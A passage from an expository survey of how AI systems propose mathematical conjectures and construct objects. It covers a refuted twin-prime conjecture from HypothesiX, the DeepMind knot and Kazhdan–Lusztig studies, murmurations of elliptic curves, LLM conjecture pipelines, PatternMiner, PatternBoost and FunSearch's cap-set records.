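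Truth is not among the conditions, which is reasonable for conjectures, since nobody may know for decades.

No major conjecture by AI had passed the test by November 2026, in He's judgement. In 2021, researchers used a neural network to help find a relation between properties of knots, but it failed on non-triviality because they proved it themselves. Number theorists are still studying murmurations, a pattern in elliptic curves found in 2022, but people had guided the discovery. The knot verdict is questionable because whether a conjecture's finders can prove it depends on their skill as well as on its depth. Now that AI systems prove difficult theorems in hours, a deep conjecture could fail for the same reason.

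Madhuparna Das argues in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* that one machine conjecture meets all three conditions. It came from HypothesiX, a system that adds a reasoning layer to OpenAI's GPT-5 and has produced 78 conjectures about primes. Das asked for a simple but non-trivial inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2.

The system's answer introduces a new function, and the case Q = 6 shows the idea. In every twin prime pair after (3, 5), the smaller prime leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6 and the larger leaves remainder 1. So there are at most as many of these pairs as there are primes with remainder 5, and likewise for remainder 1. Up to 100, 12 primes have remainder 5 and 11 have remainder 1, so there are at most 11 pairs besides (3, 5). There are actually 8 pairs, including (3, 5).

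The function B(Q, x) does the same for any Q that is a product of different primes, including 2 and 3. For each remainder r such that neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q, it counts the primes up to x with remainder r and those with remainder r + 2, then adds up the smaller counts. The conjecture is that the number of twin pairs up to x is at most B(Q, x) + 2 for every such Q and every x from 7 upwards. Das checked it for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million, found no exception, and judged a proof to be beyond current methods.

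The conjecture is false for Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13 itself, so no comparison has a prime on both sides and B(Q, x) is 0. But there are three twin pairs up to 13, (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13), which is more than the conjectured maximum of 0 + 2.

The error is easy to find and repair. B(Q, x) can undercount only because it leaves out the twin pairs that contain a prime factor of Q. Q = 30 and Q = 210 each have exactly two such pairs, so the constant 2 is enough and no test at those values could have failed. Replacing 2 with the number of omitted pairs gives a true statement, which the counting argument for Q = 6 proves. Das considered that 2 might be too small for larger Q but thought the conjecture would probably hold.

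The case that the conjecture passes the Birch test is therefore weak. Das supplied the topic and the form of the statement, then picked this conjecture out of 78 to analyse. The evidence that it can inspire research consists of four open problems that Das wrote in the same paper.

### Scoring non-triviality

Das also proposes a numerical score, since nobody can study thousands of machine conjectures by hand. It compares a new conjecture with 18 famous ones about primes. Das gave each of the 18 a mark from 1 to 10 on six features:

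- equivalent forms or strong consequences
- the difficulty of a proof
- related known results
- how easily a computer can check cases
- results that assume the conjecture
- links to other hard problems

The six marks form a list θ. If μ is the average list and Σ is the table of how the features vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)

The score measures how unusual a conjecture's marks are. A two-mark difference from the average counts for more on a feature whose marks vary little than on one whose marks vary widely. A conjecture's score is roughly the share of the 18 conjectures that are no farther from the average than it is. Das sets the score of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, to 1.

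An unusual profile isn't the same as depth. Chowla's conjecture, which Das says is widely regarded as deeper than the Riemann hypothesis, scores 0, and the twin prime conjecture scores 0.06. Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares, scores 0.94. Das accepts that a low score does not mean a conjecture is trivial, and that a conjecture far from all the others may be important or malformed. So neither a high nor a low score reliably indicates a better conjecture.

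For a new conjecture, the program also has to estimate the six marks. It averages the marks of the famous conjectures that most resemble the new one, judged mainly by wording, so a statement in the vocabulary of hard problems gets a high mark for difficulty. The false conjecture about B(Q, x) got 8.16 out of 10 for difficulty of proof. An inequality from the same session got 7.06, although Das proves it in about a page. The method may still help someone find the relevant literature, one of the uses Das suggests.

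A simpler filter discards whatever an automatic prover can prove. Das reports that another team generated over 12,000 candidate statements in Lean and kept about 3,700 that were well formed and that Lean's standard automation could not prove. This removes the most obvious statements, but what remains depends on the prover. A reasoning model may take only a minute to prove a statement that a basic routine cannot, and false statements pass the filter because they have no proof.

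A model can be asked which conjectures are interesting, but *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that machine judgements of interest differ from human ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests measuring how much people later use a concept that an AI system found, for instance by tracking citations. Later use comes closest to measuring fruitfulness, and it does not depend on a statement's wording. But it cannot help anyone choose between thousands of new conjectures, and it favours those that people happened to notice.

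## Conjectures proposed by neural networks and language models

Graffiti, HR and the Ramanujan Machine combine their ingredients by fixed rules. Researchers have since replaced those rules with trained models. Some train a model to predict one quantity from others, then work out a conjecture from what the model has learned. Others ask a language model to write conjectures.

### Reading a conjecture out of a fitted model

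Liang and colleagues illustrate the predictive method with an old result, Euler's formula for planar graphs. A planar graph is one that fits on a flat page without any lines crossing. Let V be the number of points, E the number of lines, and F the number of regions on the page, including the outside. The steps are:

1. Guess that V and E determine F.
2. Generate many connected planar graphs and count V, E and F for each.
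3. Train a model to predict F. It might learn F = 2.03 + 1.1E − 0.99V.
4. Notice that the coefficients are close to whole numbers, and conjecture that F = 2 + E − V.
5. Prove the conjecture.

The corners and edges of a cube form a planar graph with V = 8, E = 12 and F = 6. The fitted rule gives F = 7.31, while the conjecture gives the correct value, 6. The conjecture is better than the model it came from because a person who expected an exact law rounded the numbers.

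The conjecture also depends on which graphs are in the data. Two separate triangles have V = 6, E = 6 and F = 3, but the formula gives F = 2. The formula holds only for connected graphs, and someone who had sampled only connected graphs could easily overlook that condition.

### Knots

Rounding rarely works on research problems, because a neural network can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, none of which means anything alone. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a different way of interpreting a neural network to study knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space.

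Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. Some are geometric, such as the lengths and volume that come from the natural "hyperbolic" geometry of the space around most knots. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. A team from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney guessed that the geometric invariants might predict the signature.

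A network trained on the geometric invariants of a large sample of knots predicted the signature correctly for 78% of knots outside the training data, against 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2. This was good evidence of a link between the geometric invariants and the signature, but it did not show what the link was.

The team then measured how sensitive the network was to each input x by calculating how quickly the network's error L changes as x changes, |∂L/∂x|, and averaging this over all the knots. The network was most sensitive to three inputs, which describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. The complex number μ records a trip around the tube, and the number λ records a trip along it. A new network given only these three inputs was just as accurate.

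The mathematicians found that the relationship was simplest in terms of a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they named the natural slope. Google DeepMind (2021) credits the slope to Marc Lackenby, who was guided by the sensitivity measurements. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and a straight-line fit from the slope alone also reached 78%. Both the slope and the signature are 0 for the figure-eight knot, because the knot is its own mirror image and mirroring reverses the sign of both.

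The first version of the conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × volume(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The team disproved it with knots made by joining the ends of braids with many repeated twists. They had generated about 36,000 of these knots specifically to find counterexamples, after random sampling had not revealed the problem.

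To repair the statement, they brought in the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how wide the space around the knot is at its narrowest point. This was one of the next most influential inputs to the network. The theorem is that, for some constant c,

|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × volume(K) ÷ (injectivity radius of K)³

The radius seldom gets very small, so the extra factor rarely matters for a typical knot. The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thought 0.3 might be enough. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) give the proof in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. They note that others had defined quantities similar to the slope but had not connected hyperbolic geometry to the signature.

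The network provided evidence of a link and ranked the inputs. People chose the question, defined the slope, wrote both versions of the statement, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. The network's accuracy could not have shown that the first version was false, because the network had learned from the same kind of data that made that version look true.

The theorem has consequences in knot theory, for instance for the surfaces in four-dimensional space that a knot can bound. But the team's other case study, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, has a clearer record of later use. Mathematicians use these polynomials to study symmetry. Each pair of permutations, or reorderings of a list, has a polynomial and a graph of the permutations that lie between them. The combinatorial invariance conjecture, from the 1980s, is that the unlabeled graph determines the polynomial. Some of these graphs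 have more than 300,000 points, too many to study by eye.

A network predicted the polynomials from the unlabelled graphs with reasonable accuracy. The parts of each graph that most influenced its predictions contained certain kinds of line unusually often, although the network had no access to the labels that distinguish them. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a hypercube (the many-dimensional version of a cube) and a smaller graph of the original type. They proved that one particular split gives the polynomial through an explicit formula, and conjectured that every split of this kind does. They checked the conjecture on about three million graphs. If true, the conjecture would settle combinatorial invariance for permutations.

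Mathematicians were still working on this idea in 2026. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) proves a related conjecture for one class of splits and calls the approach "very promising". Later that year, OpenAI settled the invariance conjecture itself in a preprint that *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (2026) cites.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

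The knot team started with a guess about which quantities were related. Researchers found murmurations, a wave-like pattern in elliptic curves, by looking at data without such a guess.

The equation y² + y = x³ − x defines an elliptic curve. Its rank is 0 if it has finitely many solutions in whole numbers and fractions, and positive if it has infinitely many. Number theorists study such curves by counting solutions modulo a prime p, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by p. The quantity a(p) is p minus the number of these solutions. This curve has 16 solutions modulo 11, so a(11) = 11 − 16 = −5. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p, so a(p) is negative more often.

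In *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how they found the pattern. They represented each curve by its values of a(p) for the 564 primes below 4,096. A simple classifier, which gives each prime a weight and adds up the weighted values, told curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 with 96% precision.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the data. The analysis did not use any information about rank, but the sum separated the two groups of curves. The weights rose and fell in a wave when plotted against the primes.

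The same wave appears in ordinary averages. The table uses curves whose conductor, a measure of complexity, is between 200 and 400. Curves with the same a(p) at every prime count as one.

| Prime p | Average a(p), even rank | Average a(p), odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

The odd-rank and even-rank averages swap signs twice. If higher rank simply meant more solutions, the odd-rank averages should stay negative, because most of these curves have rank 0 or 1. The pattern also repeats at larger conductors. The peaks fall in the same places for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 40,000 once the plots are scaled to the same width, even though the three sets share no curves.

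Calculating these averages needs no machine learning. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that someone could have spotted the pattern in the data available to Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer in the 1950s. Machine learning helped people work out where to look, but only because they had chosen a good way to represent the curves. More sophisticated methods also detect the wave, but well-known quantities dominate their output.

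He and colleagues also suggest that a classifier like theirs would probably have led to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture if nobody had already made it. That is easier to believe in hindsight, since their classifier starts from a(p), the same quantity the conjecture uses.

Murmurations were first observed as a pattern, without a precise statement, but number theorists have taken them up more widely than any other discovery in this section. In *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, Cowan (2023) proposed an explanation based on a standard tool of number theory, but acknowledged that it ignored an error term nobody understood. Others have since proved that similar patterns occur in several related families of objects.

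The murmurations of elliptic curves themselves were harder to explain. The April 2025 revision of Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) still described the original findings as lacking any theorem or even a heuristic prediction, though it derives a version for curves ordered by the size of their coefficients. By March 2026, He and colleagues could cite 13 papers that followed from their discovery, including one in *Inventiones mathematicae*, a leading journal.

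### Conjectures that language models write

Language models can write precise conjectures in seconds, so the main work becomes filtering them. *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo, 2024) reports the algebra experiment described earlier, which left 40 conjectures without a known counterexample. They concerned soluble groups, which can be built up from commutative groups. The models wrote code to test each conjecture in GAP, a program for calculating with groups, and any counterexample was added to the prompt for the next attempt.

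According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, the models wrote 792 conjectures, about 420 of them distinct, and only about 5% of their statements got through.

A conjecture could get through without being interesting. The paper lists four randomly chosen conjectures by OpenAI's model o1. They concern the solubilizer of an element x, the set of all elements y such that x and y together generate a soluble group.

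- One says that if a group is not soluble, x and a member of its solubilizer can't generate the whole group. This is true by definition, and it passed.
- Another says which elements belong to every such solubilizer. It also passed, but it follows immediately from a theorem that group theorists published in 2006.
- A third says that if y is in the solubilizer of x, then x is not in the solubilizer of y. This is absurd, because x and y generate the same group in either order. GAP refuted it with a group of 60 elements.
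- The fourth says that if x and y generate a soluble group, some soluble maximal subgroup contains them both. (A maximal subgroup is one with nothing between it and the whole group.) The test reported a counterexample in PSL(3,2), a group of 168 elements.

The last counterexample is wrong. All the maximal subgroups of PSL(3,2) are soluble, so the conjecture holds there. It fails for A₆, because none of that group's soluble maximal subgroups contains an element of order 5. The test correctly rejected the conjecture but relied on a false counterexample, which is a risk when the same model proposes a statement and writes the code that checks it. Later papers cite the pipeline for its method, and *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* adds that conjectures from such systems often reduce immediately to known problems.

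*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) worked in Lean from the start. The system asked a language model for new statements related to each of 40 mathlib files. The automatic-prover filter described earlier, which uses a Lean routine called aesop, kept 3,776 of the 12,289 statements (31%). The system proved some of these, including facts about variants of open sets in topology.

Onda and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model on these conjectures and report that it improved. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a related system that alternates between writing conjectures and proving them, and that rediscovered a research-level theorem. But the paper calls its best statements "relatively natural to conjecture" and leaves deeper ones to future work.

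### A framework for major conjectures

In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, posted in July 2026, Wong, Zeng and colleagues sought conjectures comparable to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT Pro wrote 20 candidates, then scored its own work out of ten for how fundamental, new and potentially significant each candidate was. The highest-scoring candidate got 8.5 on all three criteria. It is the conjecture that several thresholds in random constraint problems, such as the point where solutions cease to exist, come from one underlying mechanism.

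The last stage translated each candidate into Lean. All 20 translations were valid Lean, and neither of two automatic proof tools could prove any of them. Wong and colleagues treat this as evidence that the candidates are non-trivial.

The Lean versions contain almost none of the mathematics. In the top candidate's version, any object with the label "C013.object_class" and a few similar labels stands in the relation "C013.relation". Nothing in the statement defines these labels, so a proof tool has no mathematical content to use, and a meaningless sentence in the same form would pass too. Two of the 20 candidates, titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", were not conjectures. Both passed, although GPT Pro gave them 2 out of 10 on every scale.

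The scores separate these two from the rest, but no mathematician checked whether the high scores meant anything, and the experiments did not test whether any candidate was true.

### Learning from how theorems build on one another

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, November 2026) describes an agent designed to propose better conjectures before any filtering. Many new theorems extend an old one by weakening an assumption, strengthening the conclusion or moving to a new setting. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations to earlier and later work. As it reads, it builds a graph of theorems whose links record what changed from one to the next, then looks for a plausible next step.

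The comparison agent had the same model (Claude Opus 5.5), tools and budget of $7 and one hour, but could search without a prescribed method. Each agent wrote one conjecture for each of 30 papers. Three other language models compared the two conjectures for each paper, in both orders.

Of the 90 verdicts, 50 favoured the graph-building agent, 29 favoured the other agent and 11 were ties. If each verdict is counted separately, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). But three judges looking at the same pair are likely to agree, and when the researchers counted each paper once, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

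A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers also compared the conjectures for those papers, without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture for 8 of the 12. Choosing at random would favor that agent at least 8 times about 19% of the time.

In their reasons, the judges found the graph-building agent's conjectures more significant (103 to 54), ambitious (90 to 50) and insightful (96 to 57), but less plausible (39 to 84). One example is about Wythoff Nim, in which two players take turns removing counters from two piles. A player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from the positions (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on, which follow a pattern based on the golden ratio.

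The starting paper proved that after relabeling finitely many positions as wins or losses, the original pattern eventually returns, shifted by a whole number. Both agents tried to extend this result to a wider family of games and found that whole-number shifts failed there. The unconstrained agent went back to the original game. The graph-building agent found an older paper, two citations away, with a theorem about fractional shifts in some of the other games. It conjectured a rule that covers both theorems and checked it on random examples.

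This is the kind of sensible extension of known work that the method favours. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that following citations may miss unexpected phenomena and links between distant fields. Nobody had proved any of the conjectures when the paper appeared. The preferences measure how promising the conjectures looked rather than whether anyone later used them.

### PatternMiner

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) combines the two approaches. A language-model agent does the work that people did in the knot study. It chooses something to predict, generates examples with mathematical software, trains a small model and examines what the model has learned. Then it writes a conjecture, looks for counterexamples, checks the literature and tries to find a proof.

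The researchers gave it five problems from a survey that Richard Stanley published in 2000. In most of them, the task is to find what certain whole numbers count. In (x + 1)³ = x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, for example, the 3 in front of x² is the number of ways to choose two things out of three. It is much harder to find what the numbers in Stanley's survey count.

| Problem | Sessions | New results | Rediscovered results |
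|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | Limits of a standard test for zeros; a new inequality | Two classical conditions |
| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | No theorem; one pattern in the data | Two classical bounds |
| Character-table row sums | 33 | A formula and a fast algorithm | Formulas for a special case |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | 62 | Limits on where combinatorial invariance could first fail | Invariance for smaller cases |
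| Monomial immanants | 32 | Positivity for a larger family | None |

Most of what the agent learned from its trained models was already known. Each Kronecker coefficient depends on three ways of writing n as a sum. A model trained to predict which coefficients are zero relied mainly on the largest term in each sum, which led the agent to a classical rule about the difference between n and each of these terms. If one of the three differences is greater than the other two combined, the coefficient is zero. For n = 6 and the sums 5 + 1, 5 + 1 and 3 + 3, the differences are 1, 1 and 3, so the coefficient is zero. The agent then guessed a similar rule using the two largest terms, but a counterexample refuted it.

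The new theorems came more from algebra and from collecting examples that existing tests could not explain. In the Schubert problem, the agent looked for zeros that a standard test misses unless it keeps enough information. It found cases that needed five pieces of information, then six, then seven, and would have kept going. The researchers prompted the step to a general statement by telling it to look for a construction that works for every size, which led to the theorem that no fixed amount of information is enough.

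Looking inside a trained model helped in one controlled test. Two agents each wrote a rule from the same model's predictions, and one also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers altered part of the model. That agent's rule was right for 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's. The researchers also gave two OpenAI models 15 minutes per problem without PatternMiner. These models often found formulas for special cases, but the budgets were too unequal for a fair comparison.

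The judging relied mainly on proofs and counterexamples, and every proof also went through an adversarial review. Stanley's questions were already well known, so the answers had an audience from the start. The new Schubert inequality also proves two conjectures that Chen, Fan, Xiong and Yao posed in August 2026.

The work on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials left an open conjecture whose proof would have established combinatorial invariance for the next unsolved size. OpenAI then settled invariance for every size, which removed the main reason to prove the conjecture.

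## How generative models construct mathematical objects

Liang and colleagues present constructing explicit objects as a way to show the creativity of modern AI. Such objects suit this purpose partly because a computer can check them more easily than conjectures.

Fast checking allows a simple loop in which a model proposes many objects, a program scores them, and the best ones influence what the model proposes next. Wagner's graph-building network, PatternBoost, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which date from 2021 to 2025, all use versions of this loop.

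### Building a graph line by line

*Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (Wagner, 2021) turns the construction of a graph into a game for a small neural network. A graph on 19 points has 171 possible lines, and the game goes through them in a fixed order. At each step the network receives two lists of 171 numbers, one marking the lines already in the graph and the other marking the line under consideration. The network outputs a probability, and the program includes the line with that probability.

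In each round the program generates many graphs, scores each one only once it is complete, and keeps the best few per cent. It then adjusts the network slightly to make the choices that produced those graphs more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The score is the only information the network gets about the problem, so a person only has to write a new scoring function to try a different conjecture about graphs.

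Wagner's first example is a conjecture from AutoGraphiX, a program that proposes relations between properties of graphs, much as Graffiti does. (AutoGraphiX had refuted some of Graffiti's conjectures, as *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) recounts.) The conjecture concerns two properties of a connected graph:

- The matching number μ is the largest number of lines that have no points in common.
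- The largest eigenvalue λ is the one number that allows the following: every point gets a positive weight, and the weights of each point's neighbours add up to λ times its own weight.

The conjecture is that λ + μ is at least √(n − 1) + 1 for every connected graph with n ≥ 3 points. A star, whose only lines join a central point to each of the others, gives exactly this value. Giving the centre weight √(n − 1) and every other point weight 1 shows that λ = √(n − 1), and μ = 1 because every line uses the centre.

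For connected graphs with 19 points, the conjectured minimum of λ + μ, the largest eigenvalue plus the matching number, is √18 + 1, or about 5.24. Wagner rewarded a neural network for producing graphs with low values of this sum. After about 5,000 rounds, it produced a graph with two hubs, each joined to eight points of its own and to one shared point. Weights of √10 for the hubs, 2 for the shared point and 1 for the rest give λ = √10. Every line touches a hub, so μ = 2. The total is about 5.16, which refutes the conjecture. A run typically took a few hours on an ordinary PC.

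Wagner learned afterwards that Stevanović had already refuted the conjecture with a 600-point graph. The new counterexample is much smaller, and Wagner found no counterexample with 18 points or fewer.

A person had to finish the work on another conjecture, which was that a certain sum of two distance measurements is always positive. After a few days on graphs with 30 points, the network had only lowered the sum to about 0.4. But its best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a cluster of points near the middle. Wagner enlarged that shape by hand and found a counterexample with 203 points. A graph of that size involves 20,503 yes-or-no choices, so the network had little chance of finding it directly.

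The method also depends on having a useful score. For one question, Wagner needed two graphs that share a certain list of numbers but differ in another property. Wagner tried several scores, none of which worked well, and attributed the eventual success mostly to coincidence. On a problem about grids of zeros and ones, the network did well up to about 10 rows, but calculating the score was too slow for larger grids.

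### Learning from the best finds

Networks like Wagner's become hard to train when an object takes more than a few hundred choices to build, according to *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024). This newer method, which Wagner helped develop, alternates an ordinary search with a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

One solved problem that illustrates the method is to draw as many lines as possible between 20 points without making a triangle. The maximum is 100 lines, reached by dividing the points into two groups of ten and drawing every line from one group to the other.

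A person supplies a score and a local search, which improves a graph by small changes. If the goal is a graph with many lines and no triangles, the score can be the number of lines minus twice the number of triangles. The local search deletes lines until no triangle remains, then adds random lines for as long as it can without making a triangle. Charton and colleagues ran this search 40,000 times from an empty graph. Most runs ended with around 66 lines, and the best two reached 99.

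They wrote the best quarter of these graphs as strings of zeros and ones and trained a small transformer to produce similar strings. Of the 100,000 strings it produced, only about 37,000 had the right length to describe a graph. The local search then repaired and completed these graphs. This time 47 of them ended with 99 lines and 46 with the maximum of 100. After five more rounds, nearly all the transformer's graphs had the two-group form, although nobody had programmed that form in.

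Both halves matter. Without the local search, the best triangle-free graph after fifty rounds had only 48 lines.

The most notable result concerns cubes in d dimensions. In an ordinary cube, a path of at most three edges connects any two corners. The question is how many edges one can remove from a d-dimensional cube so that a path of at most d edges still connects any two corners. A standard construction keeps 2ᵈ + C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 2 edges, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. This is 9 of the 12 edges for d = 3 and 82 of the 192 edges for d = 6. Graham had conjectured that this is the fewest possible.

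PatternBoost searched for the smallest set of edges in a d-dimensional hypercube that still connects every pair of vertices by a path of at most d edges. For d = 6 it found a set of 81 edges, the first progress on the problem in 30 years. Each candidate's score was its number of edges. The local search added random edges until all the paths were short enough, then removed random edges while they stayed short enough.

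The new graph also differs from the standard one in a way a person can describe. When the cube stands on one corner with the opposite corner at the top, the standard graph has at least one edge leading up and one leading down from every corner in between. In the 81-edge graph, several of these corners have edges leading in only one direction.

The method did worse when the forbidden shape was a ring of four lines instead of a triangle. With 33 points, the maximum is 96 lines. Fifty million runs of the local search alone reached 89, and the first version of PatternBoost reached 91 with the same number of runs. Charton and colleagues then added a comma at the end of each row in the strings, and the share of invalid strings fell from about a third to 5–10%. With this change and larger transformers, the method reached 96 after 116.5 million searches. For 34 to 40 points, its best graphs were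 6 to 10 lines short of the known maximum.

People also did much of the groundwork for one of PatternBoost's successes. The task was to choose points in a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. About three months of specialised searches had found a set of 108 points. Training a transformer on about a million of the sets from those searches led to a set of 110 points within a few days. On a different problem, a search program that the researchers wrote by hand over two weeks narrowly beat PatternBoost.

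### Cap sets

Both of these methods produce the object itself, whereas FunSearch uses a language model to write programs that build it. Its best-known application is to cap sets.

A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. A point in n dimensions is a list of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their entries in every position add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when the three entries in each position are all equal or all different.

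The two-dimensional grid has nine points and 12 lines. One line is (0,0), (0,1), (0,2). Another is (0,1), (1,2), (2,0), which wraps around the edge of the grid.

The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them add up to (0,0). Leaving out one point at a time gives the sums (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1).

No cap set in two dimensions has five points. Each of the three rows of the grid is a line, so it can contain at most two of the five points, and the rows must contain two, two and one. Let P be the point on its own in its row. Three other lines pass through P, and together they cover all the points outside that row. The other four points of the set lie on these three lines, so at least one line contains two of them as well as P, which a cap set does not allow.

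The largest cap sets in one to six dimensions have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, and mathematicians do not know the maximum in any higher dimension. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a successor to FunSearch, gives the number of ways to choose 512 of them as about 10⁷⁷⁹.

### Programs that build cap sets

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that Duede used as an example. People wrote a fixed outer program, called a skeleton, that adds points in order of priority and leaves out any that would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. Every program that finishes running therefore produces a valid cap set, and the program's score is the number of points in that set.

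The first priority function ranks all points equally. If the skeleton then takes them in numerical order, it keeps exactly the points whose entries are all 0 or 1. Any point with a 2 is excluded because it completes a line with two earlier points, one with every 2 replaced by 0 and the other with every 2 replaced by 1. This gives the four points above in two dimensions and 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions, half the number that FunSearch eventually reached.

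The loop then works as follows:

1. The system picks two stored programs, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first.
2. The prompt ends with the heading of a third, unwritten function. The model, a code-writing system called Codey, fills it in.
3. The system runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score.

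The system divides the stored programs into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success does not crowd out other approaches. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

Only 4 of 140 runs reached the 512-point set that broke the old record in eight dimensions. Because the output was a program, Romera-Paredes and colleagues could study how it worked. The program gave each point a priority that depended partly on whether a coordinate matched the one in the mirror-image position. They simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction, which resembled the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions.

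Mathematicians also want to know how quickly the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set whose dimension is the sum of theirs. The Hill cap therefore gives 112² points in 12 dimensions and 112³ in 18, a growth factor of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, per dimension. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), about 2.181, so it did not improve the known growth rate.

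A better approach uses admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the lists have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in the same positions. For any three lists, there must be a position where the entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

FunSearch found an admissible set with lists of length 12 that raised the proven growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and the researchers found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry and found one with 237,984 lists of length 24, which gives a factor of 2.2202.

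In this case, writing programs seems to have favoured structured objects. Three of the five runs at length 12 found an admissible set of the largest possible size, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. A person had to notice the symmetry and change the search to exploit it.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that an experiment with two million programs took two days of computing and cost $800 to $1,400. It also reports that, on lists of length 15, the complete system found a full-size set in two of five runs, while no run succeeded without the skeleton or without feeding good programs back to the model. The same method raised one record in information theory from 748 to 754 but only equalled the best known results in two related cases.

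Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a program can score candidates quickly, the score reflects small improvements, and a person can isolate the part of the code that needs a new idea. They consider proofs out of reach for it because there is no obvious way to score a half-finished proof.

### Where the cap-set records stand

*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) set new records for cap sets in nine and eleven dimensions in November 2026. By then, no one had reported beating the eight-dimensional record.

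| Dimension | Earlier record | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 112 | 112 (the maximum) |
| 7 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 |
| 9 | 1,082 | 1,104 |
| 10 | 2,432 | 2,432 |
| 11 | 5,504 | 5,744 |

Holden's work also explains the 512-point set. The construction starts with a cap set that stays the same when 1 and 2 trade places in two chosen positions. If the set has s points, and c of them have 0 in both positions, the construction produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points in two more dimensions. The Hill cap has s = 112 and c = 16, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 points, and this is the FunSearch set up to a change of coordinates. A 236-point set in seven dimensions has c = 40 and gives a new set of 4 × 276 = 1,104 points, which contains two copies of the FunSearch set.

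The 512-point set that FunSearch found was new in 2023, but it turns out to follow from a classical cap set by a short general recipe, which FunSearch did not find. Holden credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with helping to explore examples, write code and prepare the paper.

FunSearch's growth record, however, has since been beaten. *X-evolve* raised the lower bound on the growth factor slightly, to 2.2203, using lists of length 27. Naslund then reached 2.22175, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that the factor is greater than 2.2292. Lu's bound is about 0.009 above FunSearch's, roughly four times FunSearch's own gain over the previous record. The best upper bound is about 2.755, so the true value is still very uncertain.

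A search for better finite cap sets can never reach the best possible growth factor. Hametner and Tyrrell proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) that for any finite cap set, there is another in a higher dimension with a better growth factor.

### AlphaEvolve and 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same basic loop as FunSearch. Its language model can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch's model wrote one function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger models and needs thousands of samples rather than millions.

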